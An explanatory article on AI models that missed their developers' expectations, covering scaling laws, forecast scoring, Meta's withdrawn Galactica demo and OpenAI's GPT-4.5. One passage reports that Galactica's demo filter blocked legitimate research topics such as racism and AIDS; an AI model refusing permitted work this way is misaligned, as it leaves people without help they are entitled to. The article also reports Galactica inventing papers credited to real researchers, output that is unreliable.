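# Frontier AI models and products that fell short of their developers' expectations

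## What counts as falling short of a developer's expectations, and how can outsiders tell?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers set goals for a system before they finish building it, and their leaders often publicly predict what it will do and when. A shortfall is a result below what the developer targeted, forecast or publicly promised. Since 2022, cases have included a science model that Meta took offline after three days, late flagship models at Meta, Anthropic and Google, little-used agent products, and executives' forecasts whose dates have passed. These cases help show how well developers can foresee what their next system will do.

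Two OpenAI products fell short in different ways. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Big Technology that the language model GPT-4.5 was "that next order of magnitude" in scale, but it disappointed some of its first users in February 2025. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that July, could take on tasks such as buying the ingredients for a dinner party. Within months, fewer than a million paying subscribers were using it each week, according to *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* by Stephanie Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi of The Information. Reaching a target for computing power doesn't show that the resulting model is good, and a product may work without many people finding a use for it.

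### How developers build and measure a model

A language model begins with pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every point the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Developers follow progress by the test loss, the model's average error when predicting text outside its training data. The recipe is short, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, change the sign, and average over all the tokens:

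test loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a test loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

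Test loss falls as training compute grows. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written in FLOP (floating-point operations). A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts test loss from computing power, model size and data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used a simple version with compute alone:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

- L(C) is the test loss of a model trained with compute C.
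- C is the training compute.
- a is a positive constant that sets the size of the part of the loss that compute can reduce.
- b is a negative exponent that sets how fast this part shrinks as compute grows.
- c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable.

Developers fit the curve to small models and extend it to the large one. Shortly after the large training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss very closely, using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Large increases in spending reduce the loss only modestly. If the exponent were −0.05 (an invented figure), ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the reducible part of the loss. The formula doesn't predict how much more capable that reduction would make the model.

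Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader marks the attempt, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the test loss of the pretrained model doesn't reflect this stage, even though models learn to solve science problems and act as assistants during it. Companies shift effort between the two stages. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI found that extra post-training brought better returns.

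Post-training can produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It can also produce agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Software called a harness connects an agent's model to those tools.

Developers also have to draw out a model's abilities through prompting, tools or further training, which they call elicitation. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standard benchmarks, it usually put a few worked examples in the prompt, and for school mathematics it had the model write out its reasoning. A poor score can therefore come from poor elicitation or a weak model, which is one reason early verdicts on a new model sometimes change.

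### Four things a developer may expect

A developer may expect a system to reach a certain test loss, level of skill, or amount of use and revenue, or to be ready by a certain date. A system can meet one of these expectations and miss another.

Test loss is the easiest measure to predict, but usually the hardest for outsiders to see. OpenAI didn't publish a test-loss series covering 13 of its models until November 2026, when its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. If pretraining alone determined a model's skill, a developer that reached its predicted loss would also get the skill it hoped for.

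OpenAI's own chart fits poorly with that view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing little change in pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate from a fit made for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Kaplan's article compares loss with an index of overall capability. According to an AI-written summary of that article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o scores 127.

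A wider sample shows a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how capability changed over time among 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, comparing models with equal test loss. Capability rose by 6.9 points a year on a standard index, about half the pace of the best open models overall. Test loss is informative about capability, but a forecast based on it alone could miss about half of the improvement. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

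Skill is also harder to forecast than loss. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and made a prediction for each group. The predictions were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, even though it met its loss forecast.

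That target was a number, but developers and commentators more often speak of a "big leap" or a "small increment". Such phrases need a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement. As Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no such scale exists for AI, because each benchmark measures something related to capability and distorts it in its own way. When a company hopes for a leap, there may be no agreed way to show whether it got a leap or an increment.

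Use and revenue depend not only on a product's skill but also on price, habit and whether people can find a use for it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* lists confusion about the product's purpose alongside problems with speed, reliability and security, and we can't tell from the low numbers alone which mattered most. Opinion can also shift when measured skill barely changes. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, scored 74.5 percent on a benchmark of real software repairs, while GPT-5 itself had scored 74.9 percent on a slightly smaller set of the same tasks. Yet Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* describes a major shift in how people felt about GPT-5 and gives much of the credit to the team that built the coding tools around the model.

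A product can fall short of expectations only by missing a target date. OpenAI's leaders had hoped that ChatGPT would reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it had 910 million when Palazzolo and Drew discussed the gap in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*. Seven months after the deadline, it was close to one billion. This can accurately be called a miss of nine percent or a delay of more than half a year, and neither description implies that ChatGPT had stopped growing.

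### Evidence of what a developer expected

An outsider can call any of these results a shortfall only by knowing what the company expected beforehand. The evidence of those expectations varies widely in quality.

The best evidence of a developer's expectations is a numerical forecast it published before the result was known, because nobody can adjust it afterwards. The forecast shows what the company was willing to commit to, but only for the quantity it covers, and a cautious company can publish a figure it is sure to beat. Such forecasts are scarce. Even OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts do not quite qualify. OpenAI states that it registered its coding predictions before training ended, but it published them together with the results, so readers have only the company's word that the predictions came first.

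Dated public statements, such as interviews, blog posts and social media messages, come next. They are the natural material for scoring because their wording and timing are on record. But a chief executive speaks to investors, customers, recruits and rivals all at once, and may promise more or less than the engineers believe they can deliver. A public forecast is therefore good evidence of what a company promised, but rather weak evidence of the goal it set privately.

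It also matters when a developer states its expectations. On the day GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Fortune). OpenAI had already tested the model by then, so the warning shows what Altman expected of the public scores that week, but it cannot show what the company had hoped for when it planned the project.

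Later accounts by the team can reveal goals that no outsider knew about. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Latent Space in 2025 that the company had started that year with the goal of having "an agentic software engineer" by the end of it. He added that working out what this meant, and how to substantiate it, had been a large job in itself. The company had set a deadline before settling how to measure the goal, and a team in that position has some freedom to decide afterwards what would have counted as success. Memory and pride also shape such accounts. In an OpenAI podcast, the people who built GPT-4.5 recalled that users liked it much more than they had expected, according to a machine-made summary, Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. That may well be true, but it concerns the model's reception and leaves open whether its skills matched the plan.

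Anonymous reports in the press rank last, although they are sometimes the only sign that a company missed an internal target. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had originally intended the model that became GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. People in their position may know exactly what happened, but they may also have seen only part of the project or left on bad terms, and readers can't check. The reporter's wording adds more uncertainty. When The Information returned to the billion-user goal in 2026, its headline used the word "target", while the article described a milestone the company "was hoping to hit" and also one it "originally expected" to hit. Inside a company, a target, a hope and an expectation are different things. Staff often set targets higher than they expect to reach in order to push themselves, so missing one need not surprise anyone.

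This ranking leaves out users' disappointment because the developer may not have shared their hopes. Users base those hopes on a product's name, rumours, and how much the previous version improved. Some early users of GPT-4.5 posted its weaker scores in dismay on the same day that Altman told them not to expect high ones. A company can also be unhappy with a product that users like, if it costs too much to run. Users' reactions are evidence about the result, and good evidence where the developer's goal was popularity, but they do not show what the goal was.

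### Scoring a dated forecast

Outsiders can judge a dated public forecast more strictly than they can reach a general verdict, by fixing the claim, the measure and the due date before looking at the outcome. If they pick the measure after seeing the data, they are in effect picking the result. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. The forecast specifies a share and a final date, September 2025, but not whose code counts, or whether drafts and single-use scripts count as well as merged code (code accepted into a shared codebase).

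If the forecaster also gave a probability, p, the log score turns the outcome into a number:

- score = ln p, if the event happened by the due date
- score = ln(1 − p), if it did not

The best possible score is zero, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers.

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 |
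| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Under the log score, being more confident raises a forecaster's score a little if they are right but lowers it a lot if they are wrong. A forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong scores minus infinity. Forecasters can expect the best score when they report what they believe. If someone believes the chance is q but announces p, they should expect an average score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. Developers apply the same rule to their models, since test loss is the average log score of a model's next-token predictions, with the sign changed.

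An executive makes only a handful of such predictions, far fewer than a language model does. One failed forecast at 70 percent doesn't by itself show poor judgement, because three in ten such forecasts should fail. Only an average over many forecasts can distinguish good judgement from luck. The score also treats an event that happens a month late the same as one that never happens, so it makes sense to record the length of any delay separately.

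Most executives don't give a probability. Altman wrote in January 2025 that during the year "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. If "may" meant 20 percent, the score for a failure is −0.22. If it meant 90 percent, the score is −2.30. Readers can't tell from the sentence what probability he meant. A year later Palazzolo and Muppidi wrote that Altman had "expected" this to happen and had been overly optimistic. "Expected" suggests a probability well above one half, which Altman never stated. He also did not say how large a change in a company's output would be material, or how many companies would have to see one.

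## Why did Meta withdraw its Galactica demo after three days?

Meta's promises for Galactica, a language model for science, were far easier to check than Altman's vague sentence about agents, because anyone could try the public demo. Meta opened the demo on Tuesday 15 November 2022 and closed it that Thursday, after scientists showed that it produced false articles and made-up references in a convincing academic style. Galactica's developers had measured part of this problem before the launch, and the demo showed a warning about it with every answer.

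### How Meta built Galactica

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) built Galactica to relieve scientists of information overload. In May 2022, a single preprint server received an average of 516 papers a day. Search engines can point to papers, but people still have to combine what is in them. The team hoped a language model could do some of this work by connecting separate lines of research and writing literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes.

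Meta's researchers trained five versions of Galactica, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They kept the largest small enough to run on one server with Nvidia's A100 chips so other researchers could use it.

Galactica differed from other large models mainly in its training text. Most learned from text gathered broadly from the web, and half of the corpus for Google's PaLM came from social media conversations. Galactica's corpus held only 106 billion tokens, from sources the team chose for quality. About 48 million papers and abstracts made up 83 percent of it. The rest came from academic code, textbooks and encyclopedias, databases of chemicals and proteins, and a small set of filtered web pages.

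DeepMind had trained its Chinchilla model on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Galactica's corpus contained. Taylor and his team made up some of the difference by training on the same text about 4.25 times, for a total of 450 billion tokens. Earlier research suggested that repetition could harm a model, but Galactica's test loss kept falling for four passes. The team stopped when the largest model began to overfit at the start of the fifth, meaning that it got better at the training text but worse at new text.

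The team also added special tokens. One pair enclosed step-by-step working, and about 21,500 exercises taught the model to use it as a scratchpad before answering. Another pair enclosed every citation, with the title of the cited paper and an author's surname between them. A user could end a sentence with the opening token, and the model would fill in a reference. It predicted likely text, as it did for everything else it wrote, and did not look anything up.

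### What the test scores covered

Meta's headline results compared Galactica with larger or better-known models:

| Test | Galactica | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out 434 equations, given their names | 68.2% | GPT-3, 49.0% |
| Mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 41.3% | Chinchilla, 35.7% |
| MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems | 20.4% | PaLM, 8.8% |
| PubMedQA, questions about biomedical research | 77.6% | Previous best, 72.2% |

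These were good results for a model less than a quarter of PaLM's size, though the selection favoured Galactica. Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, scored 33.6 percent on MATH. Chinchilla did better in many of the less mathematical subjects, such as college biology, where it scored 79.9 percent to Galactica's 68.8. Taylor and colleagues had also included training questions from PubMedQA in the pretraining text, which they marked in their results.

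Meta's researchers tested citations on three sets of examples. Given the name of a machine-learning method or dataset, the largest model identified the paper that introduced it 51.9 percent of the time. For concepts from other fields, the figure was 69.1 percent. The third set was the closest to writing a paper. The model was given the text before a real citation and had to supply the reference, and it matched the original author's choice 36.6 percent of the time.

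A search system that the team had tuned for this third task scored only 8.2 percent, so they had reason to be pleased with Galactica's result. But at Galactica's rate, about four of the ten references on a page would match the original author's. Some of the other six might still be real and relevant, since several papers can often support the same sentence, but others might not exist.

### Three days online

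On the launch site, Meta said Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more, as quoted in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Meta also said there that Galactica could suggest references and help people find related papers because its training data included 360 million citations, according to a passage quoted in The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further on launch day, tweeting that anyone could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The Algorithmic Bridge called this claim "simply false".

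The first reports were mostly favorable. The Decoder described the demo's features and repeated the benchmark scores, but it also reported the range of 36.6 to 69.1 percent for citations and mentioned a bias towards well-known papers. The weakness was therefore public before the backlash.

Complaints about racist and inaccurate articles began within hours, according to Gizmodo. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew well and found that every answer was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* describes two of his tests. When he asked about reconstructing clothed 3D figures from an image or video, the model gave him a fictitious paper, with a code repository, and attributed it to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It credited another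 invented paper to Thiemo Alldieck of Google. Black worried that other authors would cite such papers and spread the false references through real ones.

Other testers also got well-written text with factual errors. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, judged 85 percent of an encyclopedia entry about him to be wrong. Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2022), requested an article about itself. Its writers couldn't tell the result from human work, except that it falsely claimed the newspaper had once been printed. They didn't save a copy, so readers can't check their account.

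Snoswell and Burgess (2022) asked Galactica to explain ideas from their own fields. The model used the right vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms. Their article, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, also reproduced screenshots of generated papers on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass.

Meta's content filter on the demo blocked legitimate subjects. People who asked about "racism" or "AIDS" got an apology and a reminder that this was a scientific language model, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* complained that the filter shut out entire categories of research. The filter was probably matching words with little regard to meaning, since it blocked a question about AIDS but allowed a paper in praise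 of eating glass.

On 17 November Meta thanked people for their feedback and announced that it had "paused the demo for now". According to a passage of MIT Technology Review's report that Hasnain reposted, LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

Meta closed only the website and left the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model, available to researchers. In 2026 people could still download the largest version from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, where the page *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* shows 701 downloads in a month. Meta evidently thought that a public writing tool was misleading people, but did not consider the model too dangerous to release.

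### Why a model trained on good papers wrote false ones

Pretraining does not check whether a sentence is true. The AI researcher Andrew Ng explained in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022) that a model can predict text well and still make up facts.

This can go wrong when the model writes a citation. If thousands of papers in the training text cite the same work after similar sentences, nearly all the probability falls on that work's title, and the model reproduces it. If the right paper came up only once, the model may have retained little of it, but it has still learned what titles in that field look like and which names go with them. It generates likely words for the title and then a likely surname. The result is a nonexistent paper credited to a real person, which is what Black saw.

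The team had measured this pattern. For an appendix to their paper, they had a version with 6.7 billion parameters name the source of 1,705 machine-learning methods, and grouped the answers by how often the training data cited the right paper:

| Citations of the right paper in the data | Correct | Wrong paper | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% |
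| 100–499 | 64.6% | 27.1% | 8.3% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The model invented more than half of its answers for the most obscure papers and none for the most famous. A tool for managing an overload of literature is most useful for papers its users don't already know, and those are the ones for which the model invented the most. The largest Galactica was probably better, since Taylor and colleagues found that citation accuracy rose steadily with model size, but they didn't report the same figures for it.

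The team also tried replacing titles with a code of letters and numbers for each paper. For papers cited only once, this cut invented references to 3.5 percent, but the model pointed to the wrong paper 94.7 percent of the time. Neither method would have been a good way to find obscure papers. The team chose titles because they gave more correct answers overall, while noting that they also carried a greater risk of invented references.

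Carefully selecting the training text did little to help, since a model can combine pieces of true sentences into a false one. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, Galactica scored 26 percent, against 21 percent for OPT, an earlier Meta model trained on ordinary text. Taylor and his co-authors called this low and concluded that data alone did not explain why language models struggle with the test. Snoswell and Burgess suspect that training on scientific text made Galactica's wrong answers sound more confident, because published papers lean towards positive results and sound certain.

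Galactica was also a base model, meaning it had been pretrained but not post-trained. The team mixed some questions and answers into the pretraining text but left instruction tuning for later work.

Galactica's benchmarks could not have shown how often whole articles would contain false statements. Most of the tests required an equation, a choice among several answers, a number or a single reference. In the test closest to free writing, the model wrote short descriptions of proteins, which the team scored by their overlap with a reference text. Nobody reported generating a few hundred encyclopedia articles and counting the false statements.

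Errors also accumulate over a long text, so a score that beats every rival on single questions may still be far too low for a tool that writes encyclopedia entries. If each statement has probability p of being right, and errors are independent, the probability that all n statements in an article are right is pⁿ. At Galactica's score of 68.2 percent for equations, a page with three equations would have all three right about 32 percent of the time. A hypothetical model that got 95 percent of its statements right would produce an error-free article of 20 statements only 36 percent of the time.

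### What the team knew beforehand

Taylor and his co-authors knew that their model invented things. They wrote that information stored in a model's weights can blend together, that citations would probably need extra support before use in a real product, and that developers needed a way to verify what language models write. Users of the demo saw a warning that "Language Models are prone to hallucinate text". The description published with the weights on Hugging Face more bluntly calls the model "often prone to hallucination", especially on less-cited concepts, and advises against using it in products without safeguards.

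The paper gives these warnings little prominence, however. Its list of limitations includes the bias towards popular papers but not the invention of papers. The measured rates of invention are in the appendix, and verification is mentioned under future work. The abstract mentions only that the model beat its rivals and could become "a new interface for science".

The authors may also have had good experiences with Galactica, which they used to suggest missing citations for their paper and to help write its abstract and conclusion. Experts can discard a bad suggestion in their own field in seconds, but someone asking for an introduction to an unfamiliar subject can't, and the launch site offered the demo to both.

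A year later Taylor gave an explanation, which Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He said that eight people had built the model, about a tenth of the usual number, and that they were overstretched. They had foreseen the likely criticisms but "lost sight of the obvious" under the workload, and released a base model "without checks". They assumed that users would act in good faith and that four disclaimers would be enough. They also hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask and use them in later training. Journalists instead tried the model outside its intended subjects, which Taylor called a free goal for them, and he said "we should have known better".

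His point about journalists is partly fair. AI Weirdness had the model complete a sentence about the number of giraffes that had flown on a lunar mission. But Black was a scientist asking about his own branch of computer science, which is close to the best case for a model trained on papers.

### Critics and defenders

The critics disagreed about whether Galactica could be fixed. Black called it an interesting research project but a dangerous tool for science. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole approach. In her view, a language model has information only about how words are distributed in its training text, so false but fluent output was "entirely predictable". Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the same university, blamed Meta for promoting Galactica as a source of facts when it behaved more like a game of autocomplete.

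LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo and compared it to driver assistance, which helps a driver who stays in charge. "It won’t write papers automatically for you", he wrote, in a post that Dataconomy quoted. That reasonably describes a writing aid, but it is hard to reconcile with his launch-day tweet about a paper with references, formulas and everything. He also argued that the misuse people feared from language models had largely not appeared. The Next Web answered that people who spread misinformation don't announce that a machine wrote it. That is true, and it makes misuse hard for either side to measure.

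Ng supported the researchers and praised their work on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the release, perhaps through limited-access trials. He thought distrust of Meta explained part of the anger. Stability AI had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica, and it became hugely popular although it also made up facts. This fits Ng's view that a model's faults alone do not determine how people respond to it.

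Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat in 2023 that "the gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big". She said that Meta had meant Galactica as research and removed the demo so that it would not mislead people. She described the release as low-key and said that Meta had "probably misjudged" the expectations around it. Meta created much of the gap itself by opening a website to everyone and offering to generate encyclopedia articles, which invited people to expect a product. Pineau also said that Galactica made things up less than other models did. The TruthfulQA scores offer some support for this, but they come from a multiple-choice test and are little evidence of how often the model invented references.

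Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica’s dis-assemblage*, blame both the technology and its presentation. They argue that the way Galactica works explains the gap between Meta's promotion and the model's output, which they call "abysmal". The citation measurements support this argument. The authors also argue that language models can't perform strong abduction, which is forming a new hypothesis to explain the evidence. This one failure can't establish that, because Galactica was a single base model from 2022 and testers complained about false facts and references, not weak hypotheses. Finally, the authors argue that a system which sorts information for scientists could leave less room for chance discoveries. That would be a drawback even if every reference were correct, and three days of public use could not show whether it would happen.

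Meta was more careful when it released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill out a form to get it, and LeCun gave the "vitriol" over Galactica as the reason. Someone leaked the weights within about a week.

### Which expectation Galactica missed

Galactica did well on test loss, which kept falling through more repeats of the training data than earlier research had led the team to expect. There is no sign that it missed a deadline. It fell short in both skill and use, although the evidence for each is different.

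Before the demo opened, Meta and LeCun had promised in public a model that could write encyclopedia articles and produce papers with relevant references. Testers showed within hours that Galactica could not do so reliably. There is no comparable evidence that it missed an internal target. The team's own tests had shown that most of its in-text citations did not match the original author's, and nobody involved has said they were counting on a higher score.

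Meta's team wrongly expected visitors to read the disclaimers, make allowances for a research project and ask useful scientific questions. Taylor and Pineau both described this mistake a year later, when they had some reason to prefer it to the charge that Meta had promised too much. Their accounts are believable because they fit the warnings and the choice of an open demo, but they don't excuse the launch claims. Meta could have tested those claims privately by asking specialists to check a sample of complete articles, and Black needed only a few questions about his own field to test them.

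## Did GPT-4.5 miss OpenAI's targets, or only the hopes placed on it?

Unlike Meta's public promises for Galactica, OpenAI's goals for GPT-4.5 were private, and people who worked at OpenAI have given conflicting accounts of them. As far as outsiders can tell, the model improved about as much as expected from its extra computing power. But it came out about eight months later than Microsoft had expected, and it was not the leap that OpenAI had reportedly wanted to call GPT-5.

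### How Orion became GPT-4.5

OpenAI began the project, called Orion, in about spring 2023, shortly after releasing GPT-4 and knowing that a large new cluster of chips was coming. The team prepared for a year before starting the main training run, according to Deciphr AI's summary of a video that OpenAI published in April 2025. Much of the preparation was trial runs, because a change that improves a small model can do nothing for a large one, or even harm it. The team started from GPT-4's design, added one change at a time and checked that each still helped as the model grew, according to a company column by Timewell.

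In April 2024, Altman told students at Stanford University that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter than GPT-4" and that OpenAI could say so "with a high degree of scientific certainty" (Kahn, 2025, *The $19.6 billion pivot*). He gave no date and no measure of how much smarter it would be.

Most of what outsiders know about the following months comes from unnamed sources. In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion was better with language but not consistently better at programming, and it could cost more to run. OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training text. The company had trained Orion partly on text written by GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, and one employee saw a risk that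 Orion would resemble those older models.

Bloomberg published a similar account the same month. Slashdot's *AI Companies Hit Development Hurdles in Race for Advanced Models* reports that Orion had struggled because there was too little programming data, and that OpenAI had moved it on to post-training.

In December 2024, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for the project, each lasting months and costing around half a billion dollars in computing. New problems came up each time, and the results fell short of what researchers had hoped. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected to see the model around the middle of 2024. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes these passages, which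 cite "people close to the project" and "people with knowledge of the matter".

Three newsrooms reported much the same story, which makes it somewhat more credible, although they may have relied on the same few people. OpenAI confirmed at the launch that it had used data from smaller models, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, did not deny that the company had stopped and restarted training, which makes the rest of the reporting more believable. Still, none of these accounts includes a numerical target that Orion missed. Researchers' hopes are a vaguer standard than a plan, and the mid-2024 date was Microsoft's expectation, which OpenAI may or may not have encouraged.

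On 12 February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and that it would be the company's last model without built-in reasoning. Gary Marcus, who had long argued that larger models alone would not be enough, inferred from the name that Orion had never met the expectations that scaling laws had implied (*OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*). When Kahn asked OpenAI whether it had been unable to build a model good enough to deserve the name GPT-5, a spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied it, but said the company was still improving both its GPT models and its reasoning models.

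### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI published these results on launch day in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). GPT-4o was its standard chat model at the time, and o3-mini was a small reasoning model, which OpenAI tested at its high setting:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
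| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table and scored almost four times as high on the mathematics problems. But o3-mini did far better at mathematics and software repairs, and it cost about a fiftieth as much, according to the blogger tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. The table doesn't include GPT-4, the model the project set out to improve on. GPT-4o already included more than a year of other improvements, so the table probably understates how much GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4.

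The results in the table also seem to conflict with the leaks. The Information's sources had found Orion no more reliable than GPT-4 at programming, and according to Kahn, the press reports described little improvement in mathematics either. The finished model was clearly better than GPT-4o at both. Post-training most likely explains the difference. Orion had only just reached that stage when Bloomberg wrote about it, so the sources may have accurately described an unfinished model.

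Factual knowledge was GPT-4.5's strongest area. On SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, it answered 62.5 percent correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o, 47 percent for o1 and 15 percent for o3-mini. Its hallucination rate, or how often it gave a made-up answer, was 37.1 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for GPT-4o and 44 percent for o1. If both rates cover all the questions, GPT-4.5 almost never declined to answer, so its hallucination rate was lower mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

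OpenAI also had people compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4.5 for between 56.8 and 63.2 percent of queries, depending on the type. In an interview that Kantrowitz (2025) published as *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Chen gave a higher figure for professional work, "almost like a 70%". *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reports an informal poll by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, in which GPT-4o won four of five rounds. Five rounds are too few to overturn OpenAI's figures, but they suggest that many people could not easily see the difference.

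In the first version of the system card, which describes the safety tests, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that it performed worse than o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI removed the "not a frontier model" sentence within hours. Kahn found no clear reason, but a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the sentence had turned out to be inaccurate. The sentence also included the claim that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", and VentureBeat did not say which part was wrong.

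OpenAI's launch post placed the model "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning", which in practice means pretraining. That claim is narrower, and the two statements can both be true, because GPT-4.5 could be the best model of its kind while a different kind of model had overtaken it. The evaluation group METR briefly tested an early version and got a compatible result, placing GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time.

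### A very expensive model with a short life

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 and $10. Willison used GPT-4.5 to summarise a long online discussion about the model, which took 154 seconds and cost $2.11. The same number of tokens would have cost about eight cents at GPT-4o's prices.

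Few programming businesses would pay that much more for seven extra points on software repairs, particularly when o3-mini was better and cheaper. OpenAI seems to have known this, since at launch it described GPT-4.5 as "not a replacement for GPT‑4o" and warned that it might not keep offering the model to developers. OpenAI was also short of chips, and Altman said ordinary paying subscribers would have to wait a week for access.

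On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that access ended on 14 July 2025 and that the company recommended the new GPT-4.1 instead. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was similar or better in key areas at a much lower cost, and that the company wanted to prioritise future models.

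Some developers were upset. In the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, one wrote that they would gladly pay more for a model that was "far far better". Subscribers could still use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT until 26 June 2026. OpenAI had announced its retirement there in the May *Model Release Notes*, as one of several older models with limited use. Low use at that point is weak evidence of demand in 2025, because by then newer models had replaced it and subscribers had to look for it in the settings.

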